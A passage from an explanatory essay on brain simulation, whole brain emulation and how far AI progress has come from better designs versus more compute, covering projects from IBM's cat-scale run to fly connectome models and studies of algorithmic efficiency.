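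For larger sizes, the researchers relied on dry runs because the computing centre limits bigger jobs. In a dry run, four processes each build the share of the network they would hold if thousands of others were running too, and the researchers measure the time and memory this takes. This is a sensible way to check whether a network would fit on a machine, but because no spikes are sent, it can't show how fast the network would run or what it would do.

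The projected network may also be smaller than a human cortex by Golosio and colleagues' own count. They put 3.5 × 10^13 connections at about 10% of the cortex's total, so the projected network's 10^14 would be less than a third. It would average 5,000 connections per neuron, fewer than half as many as the network they tested.

No report of a full run on JUPITER seems to have appeared by October 2026. *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*, from NVIDIA, which makes the machine's chips, describes four JUPITER projects. The one about the brain aims to map its cells. The LineShine run has since passed the JUPITER team's target size.

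### Why the networks produce rhythms and solve nothing

Rhythms are easy to produce in a simulation. Some neurons excite the cells they connect to and others inhibit them. When the excitatory neurons become active, they also activate the inhibitory neurons, which silence the excitatory ones after a short delay. Then the inhibition wears off and the cycle starts again. The length of a cycle depends on the delays and on the average strength of the connections, so a modeller who gets the averages about right will probably see rhythms even if the individual connections are random.

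Recognising a face depends on which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. The models don't contain this information. The scans used for the LineShine run divide the brain into 19,968 blocks, which gives about 400 million measurements of how strongly one block connects to another. The network has 100 trillion synapses, so there is one measurement for every 250,000 synapses. An average block of cortex contains about 870,000 neurons, and the scans don't show them individually. The program draws the strength and delay of each synapse at random from a bell curve.

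Because the connections are random, Feng and colleagues' program can save memory by discarding them and regenerating them from a random-number seed whenever a neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about a fifth. Regenerating the connections works only because the synapses hold no information beyond the seed and the statistics. If the network had learned anything, the program would have had to store it.

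A network that starts with random connection strengths can still improve through training, as language models do. The brain-size networks had no comparable training. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because biologists don't yet know enough about it to set its parameters across a whole brain. The synapses in IBM's network could change strength, but the network had no task, and so no error to reduce. Modha's team showed it an image of the IBM logo and noted that it was not learning the logo. The network also had no body, so it could not act on anything and learn from the result.

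This makes the runs weaker evidence against computing power being the limit than they first appear. A perfect copy of a newborn's brain, run for one second without a body, would also have shown some rhythms and solved nothing. The machines were also far too slow to simulate a childhood. One year of experience would take 2,400 years at the K computer's speed and more than four million at the speed of Izhikevich's cluster. Even someone who had the right design in 2005 or 2013 could not have used these runs to find out that it was right. The runs do count against the cruder hope that a network of the right size, with roughly the right anatomy, would start to think without being taught.

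### The quarrel over the cat

IBM's run won the 2009 Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing. Within days Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), wrote to IBM's chief technology officer to call the announcement a "scam" and a deception of the public, and sent copies to reporters. Markram had started his own simulation project, Blue Brain, with IBM's help in 2005.

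Markram's scientific complaint was that Modha's simulation lacked detail. Blue Brain divided each neuron into hundreds of electrical compartments, while Modha's neurons had one each. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) points out that the two projects had different purposes. Modha was working for a US defence research programme to develop brain-inspired electronics, and he repeatedly told journalists that he had built a "cat-scale" simulation, not a cat brain. Markram wanted to study brain disorders and hoped that his machine would one day be conscious.

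The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung thought the letter had damaged both sides. In a book excerpt that Scientific American published as *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, he says that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain. If Modha could be a fraud on those grounds, so could Markram. Seung objected that neither man had a clear criterion for success. A finished simulation could be judged by whether it behaves just like the original, but that test is useless for a model that is far from finished, and researchers need to know along the way whether they are getting closer. He also noted that Blue Brain's detailed neurons had largely random connections, because nobody had a wiring diagram of the cortex to copy.

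Markram was right that IBM's neurons were crude, but adding detail is only progress if that detail matters for thinking, and nobody knew which detail did. Jim Olds, a neuroscientist at George Mason University, told IEEE Spectrum that his field lacked a theory of cognition that could settle whether the basic unit to model is the neuron, part of a synapse, or the ion channels (the molecular gates that control a cell's electrical signals). Without such a theory, modellers couldn't tell what was safe to leave out, so they were limited here by how little was known about how the brain works.

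### Markram's ten years

Markram made his most famous promise in a 2009 lecture, saying he could simulate a human brain within ten years. Computerwoche's *Blue brain power*, an early report on the project, had already quoted him as saying that better hardware "could mean the entire human brain could be simulated within a decade".

Markram then helped persuade the European Commission to fund the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme with a budget of about €1 billion. It began in 2013 with him as one of its leaders. Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* compared the planned simulation to a flight simulator for exploring the brain. Critics attacked how the project was run, and in March 2015 it changed its leadership and scientific programme.

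That October, Blue Brain published its first major result, a model of a piece of rat cortex the size of a grain of sand. More than 80 researchers built the model, which had 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment* reports Markram's claim that simulated whisker movements gave the same results as real experiments. The model left out plasticity, and a human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons.

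Computing power was an obstacle for a model this detailed. Markram said that the rat simulation ran a billion calculations every 25 microseconds and that a human one would need a billion times more, or 4 × 10^22 a second. That factor is odd, because scaling by the number of neurons gives about 10^20 a second, roughly the peak of 100,000 H100s. Either figure was too high for him to keep his promise by 2019. But faster machines would not have supplied the missing wiring diagram, and the simpler simulations that reached human size did not think.

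The Human Brain Project had not simulated a human brain when its funding ended in 2023. *Simulating the whole brain as an alternative way to achieve AGI*, an article from that year by a researcher on the Fudan project, names The Virtual Brain as one of the Human Brain Project's most successful outcomes. That model uses one set of equations for each region of the brain instead of simulating individual neurons. Hospitals have tested it in a clinical trial on epilepsy, with what the article describes as very positive results. So one of the project's best results was a less detailed model, used for a purpose that its makers could define and check.

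### A small network that performed tasks

Chris Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, took a different approach. In 2012 his group presented Spaun, a network of 2.5 million simple neurons, about 1/650 as many as in IBM's run. It had an eye that received small images and a simulated arm with which it wrote its answers. It performed eight tasks:

- copying a handwritten digit in the same style
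- recognising digits
- learning from rewards which of several options pays best
- repeating a list in order
- counting on from a given number
- answering questions about a list, such as which digit came third
- working out a rule from a few examples and applying it
- completing a pattern of the kind found in intelligence tests

The difference lay in the design. Eliasmith's group divided Spaun into parts modelled on regions of the brain, decided what each part should calculate, and solved for the connection strengths that would make the simulated neurons calculate it. IBM's researchers had not assigned a function to any group of neurons in their network.

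But this means much of the competence came from the designers. They worked out how Spaun should represent a list and what steps it should follow to count, and the simulated neurons implemented those methods. Spaun adjusted its choices in the reward task, but it could not learn a ninth task on its own. An ordinary computer program could have done most of the same things without simulating neurons.

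That objection seems right, and it limits what Spaun can tell us about general intelligence. If every new ability has to be designed separately, the method will not reach AGI until somebody has worked out all the necessary abilities in advance. Still, Spaun tested whether one account of how brain regions cooperate could produce behaviour, and it could have failed. The larger simulations tested no such account. Eliasmith made a similar complaint about Blue Brain's rat model in 2015, when he told Scientific American that the model was far more complex than the simple things it captured.

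### The case for building them large

Shrinking a network changes how it behaves, which is a better argument for building large simulations than the hope that a big enough network will become conscious. Knight, Cope and Nowotny (2018), in *Using GPU enhanced neuronal networks to put real-time brains on board*, note that no method of scaling down a network preserves all its properties, especially the very large number of connections per neuron.

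A full-size model avoids a distortion that arises when a smaller network gives each neuron fewer inputs. Suppose a real neuron receives 10,000 independent inputs and the model includes only 100. Each remaining connection has to be 100 times stronger to keep the average input the same. Random fluctuations in the total input grow with the square root of the number of inputs, so having fewer inputs makes them 10 times smaller, but strengthening each one makes them 100 times larger. The model neuron's input is therefore 10 times noisier than the real neuron's, and the model neuron will fire at different times.

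There is some evidence that a simulation's size affects which features of brain activity it reproduces. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Tetzlaff and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2014 model that contains every neuron and synapse beneath about a square millimetre of cortex and reproduces basic features of brain activity. *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity* (Knight and Nowotny, 2020) cites data showing that other features appear only when several such circuits are modelled together, cell by cell.

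Markus Diesmann, who led the K computer run and now leads the JUPITER work, goes further, saying in remarks that Tangermann repeats that it is now clear that large networks can do things that differ in kind, not just in degree, from what small ones do. If he means that large networks have patterns of activity that small ones lack, the work just described supports him. If he means that they can perform mental tasks that small ones cannot, the runs in the table provide no evidence, because researchers didn't give the network a task in any of them. Thomas Nowotny, a co-author of both papers on the value of large models, said in the same news report that researchers can make simulations *the size* of a brain, but not simulations *of the brain*.

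The Fudan researchers do see whole-brain simulation as a possible route to AGI. *Imitating and exploring the human brain's resting and task-performing states* describes how they estimate some of their model's parameters from data and compare its output with brain scans, including scans of people performing tasks. This gives them a criterion of success, which Markram and Modha lacked, but the criterion is loose. A model could match the scan of a person doing arithmetic without being able to add, because a scan averages over enormous numbers of neurons and very different wiring could produce the same average.

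A better test of Diesmann's claim would be to train a simulated visual cortex on a task, such as recognising objects in new pictures. Researchers would train it at several sizes, using the same wiring rules and pictures. If the small versions failed however long they trained and a large one succeeded, that would be the qualitative difference he claims. Researchers should also train a second large network with its connections shuffled. If the shuffled network failed, the brain's wiring would be important for the task, and someone would have to understand it or copy it. If it did just as well, size and training would be enough for that task, which would support Moravec's view.

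## Could a brain be copied without being understood?

The modellers who built brain-size networks chose most of the connections at random because nobody had the real ones. An engineer who had them might be able to build a thinking machine without a theory of intelligence, by copying a brain part by part and running the copy. If that would work, machine intelligence doesn't have to wait for architectural understanding, because people could copy a design that evolution has already found.

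### The argument of 2008

Oxford researchers Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote *Whole Brain Emulation* after a workshop with neuroscientists and computing experts. They argue that copying a brain takes very little functional understanding, which is knowing why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. It requires detail knowledge, which is knowing how the cortex is organised and how it responds to signals. A copyist needs a database of the brain's parts and connections, plus the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Running those rules then produces everything the brain does as a whole. For instance, if rhythms help the brain to combine features into a single concept, a correct copy will produce those rhythms whether or not anyone knows what they are for.

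The argument has three main premises:

- somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions there is a sufficient level of detail, so that a copy which is right at that level can ignore anything finer
- somebody can scan a brain at that level
- scientists know the rules that each component follows well enough to write them as a program

It also assumes that a practical computer can calculate whatever in the brain affects behaviour, and that modellers can leave out most of the body.

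Sandberg and Bostrom call the first premise scale separation, and they treat it as an open question. Computers have scale separation because only the 0s and 1s affect the calculation, so someone copying a chip can ignore the fluctuating currents that produce them. Turbulent fluids lack it, so nobody can predict their large-scale flow without simulating the small-scale flow too. If the brain also lacks it, emulation is infeasible.

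They also define what counts as a copy. Suppose that a brain changes according to

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), with output O(t) = g(x(t))

Here x(t) is the brain's state at time t, I is the input from the senses, f is the rule that turns one state into the next, and g is the rule that turns a state into behaviour. A simulation only has to give nearly the same outputs when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. An emulation must also have the same f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

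No copy could track a brain exactly for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial errors in a copy grow until it diverges from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom answer that real brains are noisy and still work. A copy whose errors were smaller than that noise would do things the original might equally well have done.

### How much understanding a copy needs

A scan shows which neurons connect and gives some indication of how strongly, but it does not show how a neuron turns its inputs into spikes or how its synapses change with experience. Electron microscopes, the standard tool for this work, reveal very little about the molecules that control both processes. Turning the scan into a program therefore requires understanding how neurons compute and learn, though not how the brain works as a whole.

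Sandberg and Bostrom write that brain emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", because researchers need theories to recognise which data matter and some understanding of the brain's larger-scale behaviour to check whether the copy works.

How much understanding and computing power it takes to copy a brain depends on the level of detail. The roadmap lists eleven levels, from mental modules at the top to quantum interactions at the bottom. A program made of mental modules would need little computing power, but its author would have to know what each module computes. The physics of molecules is well understood, but simulating every molecule in a brain may never be feasible. Understanding and computing power can therefore substitute for each other, but it takes a great deal of computing power to make up for missing understanding, because the less a copyist knows about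 which details matter, the more of them the computer has to calculate. Most workshop participants expected that the level of detail needed would fall between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track chemical concentrations inside each cell. Two thought that an emulation might at first have to include the arrangement of proteins.

### A worm with 300 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the obvious test of the argument. It has 302 neurons and roughly 6,200 synapses, and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. Compute is not an obstacle, because simulating the whole nervous system would need about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s, or about a 500,000th of what one H100 can do, even with the detailed neuron model and wasteful updating described earlier for human-scale simulations.

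Forty years after the map, nobody has completely emulated the worm. The best models combine the neurons with a simulated body and surroundings, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that they reproduce some basic behaviours. Reproducing a few behaviours falls far short of matching the worm's internal workings, and researchers can't properly check for a match because they have recorded only about half of its neurons at single-cell resolution.

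The wiring map also leaves out some of the ways the worm's neurons communicate, such as by releasing chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, cite recordings in which the spread of activity through the worm did not follow the anatomical connections at all closely. They also cite work on the worm and on a small cluster of crustacean neurons that found the wiring limits how a circuit might work but doesn't determine it.

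The worm is strong evidence that a wiring map and a fast computer aren't enough to copy a brain, but much weaker evidence that the missing knowledge is deep. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Their list of unfunded projects includes the missing electrical recordings from small animals, at more than a million dollars, and a complete worm project, at more than ten million. One proposal is to stimulate the worm's neurons with optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on or off, and measure how the others respond. That would take slow, careful work but no new idea about intelligence.

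### A fly's brain from its wiring

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, and its wiring has been surprisingly informative. Researchers' most used map, FlyWire, came from a single brain. Anatomists stained the brain with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software traced the neurons from slice to slice, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting the result, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026).

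Shiu and colleagues turned this connectome into a working model of 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Every neuron follows the same equations. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts, rises or falls when spikes arrive, and leaks back towards rest. At −45 millivolts the neuron fires and resets. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses in it multiplied by a constant, 0.275 millivolts. It is positive if the sending neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them, and software had inferred which from the microscope images. The constant was the only number the team adjusted, and the rest came from the connectome or from earlier work on flies. With these values, a resting neuron fires if spikes reach it through about 160 excitatory synapses at once.

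The team first activated the neurons that taste sugar and watched a motor neuron called MN9, which helps extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube). MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs. This control, which the human-size simulations lacked, shows that the result depends on the fly's actual wiring, not just on the network's size.

They then tested the model's predictions on living flies. They used light to activate each of 106 types of neuron in flies, and checked whether the proboscis moved for the same types that made MN9 fire in the model.

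| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. That overstates its skill, because most types do nothing to the proboscis and a model that always predicted "no movement" would have scored 87%. The top row of the table is more impressive, because ten of the eleven types predicted to move the proboscis did so, whereas eleven types picked at random would have included only one or two that did. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this screen.

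The model's successes included a discovery about a group of taste neurons known as Ir94e. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, they suppressed feeding, but not when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments on flies confirmed both predictions.

The model's failures are just as useful, because they show what knowledge of the parts was missing. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron that would be active in a real brain has no effect. This probably explains why the model was wrong about a cell type called Phantom, which seems to work by silencing another inhibitory cell. The model was also wrong about Usnea, which probably signals with neuropeptides, small proteins that the model leaves out. When the team disabled a gene that Usnea would need to make neuropeptides, flies behaved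 as if Usnea had been silenced.

The model also leaves out learning, internal states such as hunger, and the shape of each neuron. It is unclear whether it would do well outside feeding and grooming, whose circuits both lead fairly directly from a sensation to a movement. Mineault notes that much of what a fly's brain does comes from its wiring, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does is learned. Copying a mammal's brain would therefore depend far more on getting right the strength of each synapse and the rules by which synapses change.

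Training can use compute and a well-chosen goal to supply some of the values that nobody has measured. Another team built a model of the fly's visual motion pathway with the real wiring and trained it on a visual task. The model then predicted how neurons in that pathway respond. Shiu and colleagues point out that such methods adjust many more numbers, 734 in one case, and require somebody to specify the task.

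### What the embodied fly added

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". Futurism also reported that the underlying model was 95% accurate at predicting movement, which matches the result for the screen of 106 cell types but not the overall result.

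Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes a combination of existing components, with the model by Shiu and colleagues as the brain. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads a few of its output neurons and moves the body.

| Part of the demonstration | What the connectome supplied | What people added |
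|---|---|---|
| Tasting food and feeling dust | The paths from the sensory neurons into the brain | Which events activate which neurons, and how strongly |
| Brain activity | The connections and the number of synapses in each | One set of equations for all neurons, and the inferred signs |
| Vision | The wiring of the motion pathway | Training on a task; vision has little effect on what the fly does |
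| Turning, speed, grooming and feeding | Activity in a few output neurons | Hand-chosen conversions from firing rates to commands |
| Leg movements in walking | Nothing directly | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |

Eon Systems compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, and it shows that much of the visible behaviour did not come from the copied brain. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and the demonstration uses only a few. The smooth walking that makes the video convincing comes from the trained controllers. The company says its results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. Its account also doesn't include a run with the body attached and the wiring shuffled, which would show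 how much the connectome contributed.

Calling the model an emulation is generous too. Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard that includes modelling the differences between cell types, and the model by Shiu and colleagues gives every neuron the same properties. (Philip Shiu led the work on that model, helped to write the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, and works for Eon Systems and holds shares in it.)

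A newer map covers the central nervous system of a male fly, which has over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, so modellers could replace some of the hand-made links between brain and body with real wiring. Its release prompted many online demonstrations in which virtual flies played video games. Mineault examined those with public source code and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said the fly had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. In others, programmers had trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, and that network could have learned the game without the fly's wiring.

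### Maps are getting cheaper faster than recordings

The cost of mapping has fallen sharply. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million in total. They put the cost of recent larval zebrafish maps at about $100 per neuron and project a cost of about $1 by 2030. The next table multiplies these last two prices by the number of neurons in each animal.

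| Animal | Neurons | Largest detailed map | Cost at $100 per neuron | Cost at $1 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | $14 million | $140,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | $7 billion | $70 million |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex | $8.6 trillion | $86 billion |

The figures for mammals are probably too low, because mammalian neurons are larger and more intricate than a fish's, and people need longer to correct the tracing. Storage is also a problem, because images of a whole human brain would fill more than a zettabyte (10^21 bytes), about a million times the memory that a human-scale simulation needs.

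Recording a living brain is harder. No team has yet captured the activity of a whole brain at single-neuron resolution in any animal. Recordings in larval zebrafish have come closest, covering about 80% of the brain. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or 1.4% of the total. Most of these recordings use calcium imaging, which detects a chemical change that follows a spike and usually takes 1 to 30 images a second, too few to separate the spikes of a busy neuron. The recordings last minutes or hours, usually with the animal's head held still.

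Zanichelli and colleagues consider a shortage of brain measurements the main barrier to better brain models. This is separate from the shortage of text and images that worries AI developers. More passive recordings would not be enough, because models with different internal settings can often fit the same recording equally well. To choose between them, researchers have to disturb particular neurons and see what changes. They also need data on the wiring and activity of the same animal, and very few datasets contain both.

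This diagnosis looks right for insects and small fish. Zanichelli and colleagues think a project costing in the low hundreds of millions of dollars could emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons within the decade. For mammals, understanding is part of what is missing. The same researchers expect single-cell recording to cover only a small part of large brains for the foreseeable future, so modellers would have to work out what most neurons do from their shape, connections and molecules, which nobody knows how to do reliably. Running even a perfect map of a human brain would require a good theory of how structure determines function, and such a theory would also make most of the missing recordings unnecessary.

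### A chip with nothing hidden

Some neuroscientists hope that enough data will lead to understanding. Jonas and Kording tested this hope in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) using the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understood completely and that ran early home computers and games consoles. Another group had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and traced the wiring of its 3,510 switching transistors to produce a complete wiring map, or connectome. A simulator built from this map could start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and Jonas and Kording could read the state of every transistor at every moment.

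The simulated chip supports Sandberg and Bostrom's view of copying, because it runs the games even though nothing in the simulator concerns games or arithmetic. But the chip meets their conditions unusually well, since all its transistors are of one type and engineers know exactly how that type behaves. The photographs also missed one layer of the chip, so the group had to infer another 1,018 transistors from the pattern of the circuit, which takes some knowledge of how such circuits work.

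Jonas and Kording then studied the chip as neuroscientists study brains. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling a single transistor stopped all three games in 1,560 cases, none in 1,565, and only one in 186. The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game, but a careless researcher might conclude from the 186 cases that some transistors were dedicated to Donkey Kong.

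Other standard methods gave results that were just as misleading. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although their function was not directly related to it. An algorithm that sorts parts by their connections found several types of transistor, though the chip physically has only one. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the calculation. A search for the main patterns across all the transistors correctly identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but these findings don't explain how the chip processes information.

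So even complete data and a perfect copy did not produce understanding with the methods Jonas and Kording tried. The result doesn't extend to every possible method. They watched the chip only while it started three games, and they say they would have learned more if they had made it repeat a single operation, or had known to look for a circuit that adds. The second suggestion matters more here because it means that a researcher needs some theory of what a system might be computing before the data become informative. The methods could also work better on brains, which differ from chips in many ways, but Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect it.

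An engineer who doesn't understand what he has copied can't tell what to leave out, so his copy will be slow. The simulated 6502 ran at 1,000 clock cycles a second, while the original chip ran at about a million. Programmers who know the chip's instructions can write an emulator that ignores the transistors and plays the same games at full speed on an ordinary computer. A working brain emulation would at least let researchers look for similar simplifications, by removing one sort of biological detail at a time and checking whether the copy could still think and learn. But each trial would take the computing power of a whole-brain simulation.

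## Has AI advanced through better designs or through more computation?

No one has yet built a thinking machine by copying a brain. Engineers came up with the designs in use today and tested them on computers that grew faster every year. Researchers have tried to estimate how much of the progress came from the designs and how much from the computers. Their estimates of how quickly better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers measured.

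### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for computation is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). Sutton looked back over 70 years of research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He thinks researchers miss this because they work as if their computers will never get faster. If that were true, the main way to improve a program would be to build in what people know about the problem. But much faster computers become available in slightly more time than a typical project takes, and methods that can use the extra power then overtake the hand-built ones.

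Sutton gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive, deep search through possible moves. Sutton recalls that this dismayed researchers who had spent years on methods that drew on human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves beat the best Go players. In speech recognition, statistical methods that needed far more calculation replaced programs based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that learn their own features from pictures replaced programs written to look for edges or simple solid shapes.

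These cases don't isolate the contribution of computation, because every winning method was also new. Even on the computers of 2016, the Go programs of the 1990s would almost certainly have lost to a champion.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, made a related objection within a week, in a post called *A Better Lesson*. He argued that people were still contributing ingenuity, now through the architecture and the data. For example, people designed image-labelling networks to pass every part of a picture through the same small detectors, so a network that can recognise a cat in one corner can recognise it in another. People also collected and labelled the training pictures. Brooks wanted any comparison to count everything a solution requires, including this labour.

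Sutton's essay had already granted that modern vision networks keep the shared detectors and a few similar assumptions. So he and Brooks mostly agree about the facts, and disagree about whether these assumptions are a minor convenience or a large piece of human knowledge. The transformer's use for both text and images has since favoured Sutton, because designers no longer need a separate architecture for each problem. But developers also spend far more effort on choosing and cleaning data than they did in 2019, which favours Brooks.

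On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, Sutton had doubts about large language models as a confirmation of the bitter lesson, though many people took them as the best one. He agreed that they use enormous amounts of computation, but said they also build in a great deal of human knowledge because they learn by imitating text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. Developers have moved some way toward his approach by adding reinforcement learning, though they still train the models on text first.

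The bitter lesson is Sutton's claim that the designs that last are those that keep improving as computing power grows. Researchers can test this by training different designs at several sizes.

### How to divide the credit

Three researchers compared the effects of better methods and better hardware on SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a long logical formula true. They ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so in that field about twenty years of better methods helped roughly as much as twenty years of better hardware.

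In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) describe that experiment and then attempt something similar for language models. A real swap is impractical there because nobody has trained the networks of 2012 at today's scale. Ho and colleagues measure improvements as compute-equivalent gains. If a new design reaches a given loss with a tenth of the compute the old one needed, its compute-equivalent gain is 10.

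They started from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues used and added the passage of time:

L = A/(N × e^(gt))^a + B/(D × e^(ht))^b

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, g is the yearly rate at which designers learn to make better use of parameters, and h is the corresponding rate for data. A network from a later year therefore performs as if it had more parameters and more text than it really has. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two rates add up to a single rate for compute. (Most of their fits leave out E, the unavoidable loss, because their data could not pin it down.)

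They fitted this formula to about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year. Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000 times. (Later papers often give the period as 2012 to 2023.) Over the same years, the compute that developers used grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which allows multiplied gains to be added, compute accounts for a little under 60% of the combined growth.

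No pair of models in the data shows a gain near 22,000. Ho and colleagues call the figure a naive extrapolation and warn that some innovations may work only at large scale, while others may stop helping at that scale.

They also estimated shares directly, using a method from game theory called the Shapley value. Suppose a new model has both a better design and more compute than an old one. The credit each improvement gets usually depends on which is added to the old model first, so the Shapley value averages the credit over all possible orders. The table adds up their results for several pairs of models. The recurrent network in the first row is an older design that reads text one step at a time, and the LSTM is a refinement of it.

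| Earlier model | Later model | Credit to more parameters and data | Credit to better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% |

Overall, Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement to scale and 5 to 40% to methods. The second row attributes four-fifths of the improvement to scale, even though it covers the arrival of the transformer, the most important change of architecture in the period. This is because the formula assumes that methods improve smoothly over time, so it gives them the same credit in those two years as in any other two.

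When Ho and colleagues included a separate term for the transformer in their model, they estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. A gain of 7.2 equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. They add that the estimate could be too low if the transformer also made it worthwhile to use more compute, because some of the gains attributed to scale would then be due to the design.

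### Testing the parts one at a time

If better methods produced a 22,000-fold gain, we should be able to find the inventions responsible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for them with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. The researchers swapped individual parts of a small modern transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, for other versions and compared how much compute each network needed to reach the same loss.

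| Part | What it does | Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | The calculation each unit applies to its input | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding | Tells the network the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | After each block to before it | 1.87 |
| Optimiser | The rule for adjusting the weights | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
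| Learning-rate schedule | How the size of the adjustments changes during training | Several common versions | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes alone halves the compute needed, and their combined effect is smaller than the individual results suggest. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with older versions of four parts: the activation function, the normalisation, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but they measured only 1.33 times. For the full change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplication predicted a gain of 21.7 times, but they measured 7.9.

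The likely reason is that the parts of a design work best with one another. An old part works less well in a modern network than in the one it came from, so the test exaggerates the benefit of its replacement. For instance, AdamW and its close relative Adam help transformers considerably, but the best LSTMs mostly used other optimisers.

Some improvements were too hard to test on such a small network, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures from other studies. They used a factor of 2 for mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each token), up to 3 for better data, and about 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplied by 7.9, these give a total gain of about 76. The 2024 estimate is 290 times larger. Either that estimate was far too high, or some of the improvements help large models much more than small ones.

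### A gain that grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute. In the curve's equation, C is the training compute in FLOP and 1.9 is their estimate of the unavoidable loss.

- LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067
- Retro transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9/C^0.089
- Modern transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

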